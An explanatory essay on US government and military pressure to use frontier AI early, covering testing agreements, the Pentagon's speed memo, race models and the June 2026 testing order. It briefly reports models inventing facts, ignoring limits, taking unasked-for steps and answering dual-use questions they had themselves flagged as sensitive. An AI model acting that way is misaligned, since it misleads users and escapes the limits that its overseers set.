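# Government and military pressure to use frontier AI before its risks are understood

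## Who holds frontier models and who in government wants them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few private companies train such models. The main ones in the United States include Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have agreed to let a government body test their models before public release. Governments also want to start using the models early, in office work, intelligence analysis and military operations. But the developer, the company that trains a model and decides who may use it, often does not fully understand the model itself.

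### Why a model's abilities come to light after training

The developer of a frontier model cannot specify its abilities in advance the way an engineer specifies the load a bridge must carry. The developer's staff choose a design, gather an enormous quantity of text, code and images, and run a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts that material well. Further training then rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The developer can aim this process at broad skills such as programming, but cannot set how good the model will be at finding flaws in a web browser, so someone has to test the model to find out.

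More computing power generally yields a more able model, so developers can roughly predict what a new model will be able to do. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how the US government might run its own AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that the relation between computing power and performance is poorly understood and that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. She makes this point briefly and relies on earlier work for it. She concludes that reporting on dangerous abilities should start during training, because thieves can steal a model, and insiders can misuse it, before any release.

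A model's capabilities are still not fully known when it is released. A company's testers have limited time, while its customers may spend months trying things that no tester thought of. The same model may also fail at a task in a plain chat window but complete it when given a code editor, a search tool and several hours to work.

Developers keep some control over what people do with a finished model through safeguards and usage policies. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain requests, and a developer can loosen them for a chosen customer. A usage policy is the developer's written rules on what customers may do. When OpenAI won a military contract in June 2025, an OpenAI official told the trade publication Breaking Defense that every use had to follow the company's policies, which barred using its models to develop or use weapons (*‘OpenAI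 For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, 2025).

Classified networks, which governments keep apart from the public internet to hold secret information, complicate this control. An agency that wants to use a model there needs a copy running on approved servers inside the network, and the developer's uncleared staff cannot monitor that copy as they would a public service. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how vendors began to deliver models into such settings in 2024 and 2025. They also consider the government's side, arguing that a supplier's updates to its model or filters can unintentionally change what a military user is able to do. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

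### The agencies

The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a turn away from "safety". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of the relevant documents use the older abbreviation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical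 weapons.

The office is small for that job. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models. The Associated Press reported that the American center had no permanent head in November 2026. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the news agency that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the former officials' account remains unconfirmed.

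Intelligence agencies have a different interest. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs, since the agency can help fix a flaw in American systems and use the same flaw to break into foreign ones. An agency like this can therefore learn how dangerous a model is and how useful it is from the same experiment.

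The Defense Department, also called the Pentagon, is the largest potential military user. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that made "Department of War" a secondary title, which officials may use in correspondence and public statements. A permanent change would take further action, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a defense bill containing the new name (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating that year's defense bill in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so "Defense Department" remains the legal name.

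The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed the 2025 contracts with frontier developers. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed that office too, as the Super Intelligence Office. These changes follow a September 2026 presidential order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, so "SI" in recent government documents can be read as "AI".

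The White House directs both the agencies that test frontier models and those that use them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, known as NSPM-11, told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to widen their access to frontier models through partnerships with industry. It also asked for reliable and controllable systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to study risks, opportunities and the federal response. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He therefore oversees the intelligence agencies, which use these models, and also runs the review of the models' risks.

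### Access for testing and access for use

Early access means that a government or another selected partner gets a model before general release. Access for testing lets the partner measure what the model can do and how it fails, while access for use lets an agency do its own work with the model, such as summarizing intercepted messages, planning logistics or listing weaknesses in someone's network. In the United States, different offices usually handle the two. CAISI signs voluntary testing agreements, while a body such as the CDAO pays for use under contracts.

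The difference is not visible in the software. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. This practice makes sense because a tester whose requests are all refused learns about the safeguards but very little about what the model can do. The agreements also support work in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part.

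Suppose a developer places a copy of an unreleased model on a classified server, with its refusals on cyberattacks switched off. On Monday an evaluator gives it a practice program in which colleagues have planted ten flaws, and counts how many it finds. On Tuesday an analyst from an intelligence agency gives the same copy a program that a foreign ministry runs, and saves the flaws it finds for later. The government is testing the model on Monday and using it on Tuesday, but the weights, the server and possibly even the wording of the request are the same. Only the agreement, the logs and the people in charge can keep access granted for testing from being used for intelligence work.

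This example is hypothetical. NIST's announcement covers evaluation, research and information-sharing, and does not mention operational work with the test copies. The possibility still matters to developers, because a developer might willingly provide an unguarded copy for measurement but refuse to provide it for operations. It also matters to the public, because a test can inform the decision about whether to use a model, whereas operational use means someone has already made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

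The government can fairly reply that staff who work with a model every day find errors that no prepared set of questions would have produced. The Pentagon presented its 2025 contracts partly in these terms. CDAO (2025) said that they would broaden the department's experience with frontier AI and help the companies understand national security needs. A cautious trial on real office work therefore lies somewhere between the two kinds of access. But such a trial produces evidence only once the model is in use, and how much that matters depends on the task, since a bad summary of a procurement rule wastes an afternoon while a bad summary of who is inside a building could get people killed.

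### What governments do not know

Officials who talk about uncertainty over frontier AI may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

One question is what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network or help a novice make a toxic chemical. Testers set it tasks and score the results. Success is strong evidence that the model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since better tools or a better request might have drawn the ability out.

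Another is how the model misbehaves: whether it invents facts, ignores limits, answers what it should refuse or takes steps that nobody asked for. A model's score for ability is a poor guide to its conduct, as a chemistry test that the company Scale AI built with CAISI shows. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on 600 questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026. The best models got roughly 67 percent right. But the models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use, which Scale's research lead called the result that surprised her most.

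A government may know its own suppliers' models well and still have little idea what a foreign laboratory is running in private. Testing helps only if the government can get hold of the rival's model. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai published the weights in June 2026 for anyone to download. For unreleased systems, governments depend on intelligence gathering and guesswork.

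Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A report that a rival may have a powerful cyber model does not show whether an American model is reliable enough for analysts to use, though an official could cite it as a reason to give them one sooner. A model that shows no sign of one kind of misconduct in testing may still have a dangerous skill.

### Policy before 2026

Federal policy on early access began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Companies had to tell the government of plans to train such a model, describe how they would limit its hazards and share the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order never required any particular test. The AI Safety Institute added voluntary access in August 2024, when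 it announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 24, 2024, Biden issued a national security memorandum, NSM-25, which the 2023 order had called for. It told agencies to "act decisively" in adopting AI while guarding against its risks, according to GZERO Media (2024), and gave the AI Safety Institute the lead on testing guidance, according to the National Law Review. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum in June 2026. Without the reporting requirement, the government could see an unreleased model mainly by asking the developer or becoming its customer.

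The Pentagon became a customer of frontier AI developers in the summer of 2025. A task force had studied generative AI for almost 18 months before giving it a guarded approval in December 2024, and the Marine Corps was telling its people to "distrust and verify" every output. In June 2025 OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in both office work and warfighting. On July 14 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling; OpenAI's is probably the June contract counted again. A ceiling only limits spending, and at signing the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI. Breaking Defense calculated that even the full $200 million would equal only 2 percent of the company's claimed yearly revenue. The contracts mattered more for the working relationship they began, under usage policies that the developers had written.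 In early 2026 a dispute with Anthropic over such limits ended with the Pentagon treating the company as a supply chain risk.

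## Why uncertainty about a rival pushes governments to move first

### The Pentagon's argument for speed

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum making the case for using frontier AI early (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its makers and users want. Hegseth did not define the word, but he probably meant that the department should field a model that may misbehave rather than wait for one that is less likely to.

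Hegseth wanted new models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Models change so quickly, he reasoned, that a force that takes a year to approve them will always be working with an old one. He also expects soldiers to learn what a model is good for mainly by using it, so that the military with the shortest cycle of trial and correction pulls ahead. Slow approval delays that learning. He has some grounds for complaint, since Microsoft needed 18 months to get an OpenAI model onto the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, similarly thinks the department has used too little AI in the past.

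Three days after signing the memo, Hegseth gave a speech at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. DefenseScoop quoted him saying that the country was playing "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences", and The Washington Times (2026) reported his complaint that the country could not wait a decade for established contractors to deliver "a perfect system". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the memo was the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, so the wish for speed predates Hegseth's time in office.

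On testing, the memo went further than earlier expressions of impatience. Hegseth listed test and evaluation, the military's process for checking that a system works and is safe enough, among the "blockers" that slow fielding. He set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Commanders at war accept defective weapons, sometimes rightly, because going without them also gets soldiers killed. But they can usually see the harm a month's delay does, while a peacetime official has to guess at it, mostly from incomplete intelligence about China.

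Hegseth's sentence holds only if delay gives a rival an advantage that the United States cannot easily win back, early fielding makes the force better at its work, and the models' faults are rare, mild or easy to repair in service. Even then, the sentence compares the total risk of slowness with the total risk of misbehavior, while an official deciding whether to run a particular test needs to know how much harm that delay would do and what share of the misbehavior risk the test would remove. The memo also applies the same rule to contract paperwork and to what Hegseth called "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

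### A worked decision

Suppose an agency can field a model today or test it for a month first. The model has a hidden serious fault with probability p = 10%, and the fault would do harm of H = 100 in arbitrary units. The test catches a share d = 70% of such faults, and the staff repair those. The month's delay does harm of c = 4 in the same units.

If the agency fields the model now, it loses p × H = 10 on average. If it tests first, it loses c = 4 from the delay and an average of p × (1 − d) × H = 3 from the faults that testing misses, for a total of 7. Testing first is better as long as the loss from the delay is smaller than the average harm that testing prevents, which is p × d × H = 7.

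| Chance of a serious fault | Share the test catches | Average loss, field now | Average loss, test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 10 | 7 |
| 2% | 70% | 2 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 35% | 10 | 10.5 |

If the chance of a fault is 2 percent, fielding now is the better choice. Above about 5.7 percent, waiting is better. Nobody has measured that chance for a frontier model in a particular military job, so an official who believes it is 2 percent and one who believes it is 10 percent cannot settle who is right, and each can present their decision as simple prudence. The harm from a month's delay is no better known.

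In the bottom row, the test catches only 35 percent of faults but takes just as long, so it is no longer worth the wait. Poor tests therefore strengthen the case for speed, even when the danger is as large as the critics fear.

An official who is unsure can sometimes do better by learning more before she chooses between fielding the model now and testing it first. Suppose she thinks 2 percent and 10 percent are equally likely. Her expected losses are then nearly equal, at 6 for fielding now and 5.8 for testing. If she could first find out which figure was right, she would field the model at 2 percent, losing 2, and test it at 10 percent, losing 7, for an average loss of 4.5. That is 1.3 less than she would expect to lose by testing without the information, so a few days' trial by a small team on low-stakes work would be worthwhile if it settled the question and added less than 1.3 to her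 losses.

The example treats a loss of 100 as equal to ten losses of 10, although an agency can recover from ten bad reports more easily than from the theft of a list of informants. It also covers only one decision, whereas the Pentagon wants a stream of new models. If each of ten models independently has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault and the agency fields them all untested, the chance of at least one serious fault is about 65 percent. Using the better test on each model lowers that chance to about 26 percent. Repeated testing also takes less work, since staff can reuse last month's test on this month's model.

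Using an average loss of 4 for a delay leaves out something that favors Hegseth's position. A delay probably does almost no harm in most months and a great deal in the month when a war begins, so the average may really represent a 1 percent chance of losing 400. The average will do little to reassure officials who have to answer for that month.

### What the race models assume and find

The example also treats the loss from delay as fixed, when it depends on what the rival does meanwhile. In the standard theory of investment, waiting is more valuable when a mistake would do more damage, so everyone should be patient with a dangerous project. The fear of coming second reduces that value. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players end up racing as if the danger were absent, however large the catastrophe. Intuitively, if a rival will deploy anyway,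 a shared disaster reaches a country whether or not it held back, and only the prize still depends on its choice. This result requires a disaster that everyone shares. A faulty model on a Pentagon network would mostly hurt the United States and whoever is near its weapons, so the Pentagon has a selfish reason to test.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each draws a level of skill at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward rivals. At e = 0,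 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Nobody in the model is reckless or mistaken. Each team gives up some safety because the others do, and stops when a little more speed would no longer repay the added risk. The answer depends on what the teams know about one another's skill. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

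| Maximum skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, not as forecasts. Risk falls when skill matters more relative to corner-cutting, and when the rivals dislike each other less. It is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Risk can be higher either when teams know only their own skill or when they know everyone's, because the danger arises in different situations. A team that knows only its own skill cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When the teams know everyone's skill, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are very capable.

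In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams were in nearly total ignorance, since nobody knew which route led to powerful AI. Developers now publish their scores on shared tests within hours of a release, so this reassuring ignorance has gone.

The model makes the better team certain to win, which is a strong assumption. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it. Their players are two states racing to put a dangerous military technology into use. A state's performance, k, is again its skill minus its safety, but performance now only shifts the odds:

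Probability that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead settles the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m = 1, 65 percent if m = 6 and 99 percent if m = 50. In most settings, more decisive races are more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning. When the outcome depends mostly on luck, the same sacrifice improves the odds only slightly, so both states stay careful.

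### When learning about a rival helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether better intelligence makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is. States compete less when they discover a wide gap, since the leader has room to be cautious and the laggard gains little from haste, but they drop their precautions to get in front when they discover they are nearly level. At low or moderate decisiveness, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge is safer than private. At high decisiveness, the second can outweigh it. In the main case they plot, with high enmity, the switch comes when decisiveness (m) reaches 6.

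They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. It kept building anyway, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The case is close to the worry about AI today. It fits the model only loosely, though, because states in the model may lack information about a rival but never receive a false estimate.

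Accurate news about a rival can also speed up a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, showing everyone that the two countries were close, President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite program. A launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January. These examples were chosen to illustrate the theory and do not test it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

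A wide gap between rivals may not make them more cautious if they are bitter enemies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that if the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state avoids a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize an earlier version of the paper as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

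Knowing what a rival can do is different from knowing whether it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the second kind of information in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model of two companies that they think may also apply to states. Each step forward raises a company's profits but adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company continues whatever its rival does, as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. Past that point, each company would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

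If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where a company left racing alone would want to stop, because each expects the other to follow its lead. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. When each company thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection mostly helps, but at middling levels of trust, initial improvements can make things worse because each company is tempted to let the other stop first.

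Information about how capable a rival's models are may ease or intensify a race, while quick, reliable evidence that the rival is holding back usually eases it. Governments have far more information about capability than about restraint. They can download and test a Chinese model, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a Chinese general has decided to wait.

These models fit the building of the first very powerful AI much better than the Pentagon's decision about adopting existing systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes entirely from developing the technology, not from using it. Adoption also doesn't usually have a single winner. Two armies can both install a system that schedules repairs, and neither loses much by being a month behind. Cyber operations are closer to the models, because it matters a great deal who finds a software flaw first. The case for haste is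 therefore much stronger for a tool that finds such flaws than for most of what the Pentagon buys.

### What the evidence shows about China

Published estimates put China's best models months behind America's. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts openly released Chinese models three to six months behind. It says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledged such a gap when it released its V4 model, and it cites a figure of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, relaying The New York Times, reports that American experts think the gap could be six months or less. These figures are all second-hand and may rest on different tests.

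Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the figures also leave out China's unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. The uncertainty doesn't favor either possibility, but an official who wants to hurry will think of the smaller gap.

Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and each American model spends a month in testing before the military uses it. The military would then be a month behind the newest American model. This delay would not grow with each release, because testers can work on one model while developers build the next. The American military would still be about five months ahead of a Chinese military that installed every new model on the day of its release. This calculation is crude, and it fails if the delay is a year and a half, as with Microsoft's cloud approval. But it suggests that Hegseth's complaint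 applies better to long queues and paperwork than to a month of testing.

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months matters little because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, connects them to command systems and gives them better data. This argument is the best support for the memo's emphasis on adoption. It also implies that most of the work is in data, training and integration, much of which can continue while testers examine the model.

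China's military has shown interest in using AI. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report based partly on Chinese procurement records. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), an agency story reworked by ChinaTechNews, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sought servers that could run DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. It wanted AI for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in cyber training, and for writing medical records. It had also explored several Chinese models for software development on isolated internal networks. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of the developer Zhipu, most recently in August, though what they discussed is unknown.

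These records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what works. A tender for servers does not show that officers rely on the model, that it performs well, or that anyone skipped a test to get it sooner. The committees' chairmen were also arguing for wider federal restrictions on Chinese models. That does not make the records false, but it may have influenced which ones were selected.

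Some of China's progress may come from American models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI systems for defense purposes (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If so, releasing American models faster to stay ahead of China can also help China.

### Whether "arms race" is the right description

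Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in the memo, and some critics think such language does harm. One complaint is that it is inaccurate. An arms race sets one side's weapons against the other's, but a good deal of military AI does work that poses little threat to the other country, such as writing up medical records in China and speeding up contracting in the United States. A department that thinks of all this as a race may also measure the wrong things. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the memo defines success as rapid adoption rather than reliability or performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but the memo contains no measure of how often a model fails.

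Critics also complain that talk of a race helps to produce one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, which advocates of racing tend to hold, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most mental work.) The paper argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that people may overestimate the prize, so a country can harm its own interests by racing. The paper is about developing AGI, but a rush to adopt AI could provoke rivals in the same way. Chinese planners can read that the Pentagon has put itself on a wartime footing, and raise their own targets in response. Establishing how far they have done so requires evidence about Chinese decisions, which a model of payoffs doesn't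 provide.

Defenders of speed reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, and that restraint is worthless if nobody can check that it is mutual. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for more arms control but gives some support to the second point. Nuclear treaties relied on physical measurement. Under one, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. No instrument can do the same for an AI model. Private companies build the models, copies are easy to make, and the technology can change while diplomats are still negotiating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping first looks foolish when rivals have poor visibility and little trust, as the United States and China do.

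In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, responded to calls to slow AI development, which had grown louder after an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes Stanley as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", and also that the American technology sector is ahead and will stay ahead. These claims are in some tension, because a leader who is confident of keeping a lead has time to work on safety. Hindustan Times reports that a recently departed official used nearly the same phrase about giving up Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds weaknesses in software. Neither official was talking about a month of testing before a model goes into use.

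## How governments get models before release

Outside testers can spend a month on a model before release only if they get it a month early. American developers can provide this early access through two voluntary arrangements. CAISI tests models under an agreement with each developer, and since August 2026 the White House has run a separate framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026. White House offices have also made direct requests to developers, which have had a more visible effect on who gets a model and when.

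The order also refers to "trusted partners", organizations that get a covered model early. On paper the two arrangements compare like this:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under the June 2 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | CAISI and the developer, who sign an agreement | The developer, who asks whether its model is covered |
| What officials test | Abilities that could threaten national security, including cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons | Cyber abilities only |
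| Which version | Often one with reduced or no safeguards | No rule in the order |
| Where it runs | Ordinary or classified settings | No rule in the order, though the tests are classified |
| For how long | No limit in NIST's announcement | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| Who sees the results | CAISI, experts from other agencies and the developer | The agencies, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
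| What can follow | Changes that the developer chooses to make | A joint choice of trusted partners |

### What the CAISI agreements provide

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the older two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling them "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do and usually contains little that either can enforce in court. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts all five major American frontier labs as participants.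 That count excludes Meta, which the White House included in its own talks about testing that August.

Developers often give testers a copy of the model with few or no safeguards, but testers also need an ordinary copy to test the safeguards themselves. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and UK AISI looked for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, and that both companies then published descriptions of the improvements they made as a result. Because the companies themselves credited the testers, this is fairly good evidence that such tests do some good.

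Classified settings matter because a good test question can itself be secret. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a nerve agent may have to compare its answers with classified information.

Officials outside CAISI also learn the results. The center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security, and evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through it. NIST hopes the agreements will lead developers to improve their products voluntarily and give the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. NIST's announcement does not mention any power to delay a release because of what testers find.

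### How the June 2 order came about

In early May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. A working group of technology executives and officials would design the process. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's cyber office was separately working on a plan to make the Pentagon test models for safety before federal, state or local governments deployed them.

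Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Other technology leaders reportedly called him too, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes Trump as saying, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," but the quote doesn't specify which aspects. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to worries that the draft could make American AI less competitive. The version he signed on June 2 is narrower and close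 to the one requested by the officials who wanted first access without a veto.

### What the order provides

Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The Commerce Department only had to be consulted, through NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

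The departments had to build a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides how high a model must score to become a covered frontier model. Before deciding, the director consults the National Cyber Director (who runs the White House's cyber office), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials.

The departments also had to work with developers to design a framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The two can then choose those partners together.

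The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, and the public may wait much longer. Press accounts often describe this as a 30-day review before release, which is slightly wrong. The order sets no time limit on the earlier step, in which the government works out whether the model is covered.

Suppose a developer submits a model on March 1 and the NSA takes two weeks to test it. If the government then keeps the model for the full 30 days, its partners get it on April 14. If they have exclusive access for three weeks, the public gets it on May 5. The process takes 65 days, but the order limits only 30 of them. If the NSA needed a copy of the model for its tests, the government would have had it for 44 days before any partner did. The two-week and three-week periods are hypothetical, and a developer could agree to a much shorter schedule.

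The government's best argument for getting models before release is defensive. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can find it for anyone who uses it, so the hospital's defenders should have the model before criminals do. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The government's early access helps these defenders only if it shares what it learns with them.

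Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An official therefore cannot cite Section 3 as authority to block a release, but the government keeps any powers it has under other laws, and a White House office can still make informal requests.

About three weeks later, while officials were still working on the framework, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source for this and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.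 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

For those weeks, OpenAI was in much the same position as it would have been under a preclearance rule, though it may not have felt forced. Anthropic had recently withdrawn two models over a Commerce Department directive, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration since before that.

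### After the August deadline

The 60 days ran out on Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) describes tests of whether a model can uncover software flaws or support sophisticated attacks, with access for up to 30 days. Most of these details were already in the order. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start.

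On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies pitched ideas to keep their federal contracts. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still had not released the framework.

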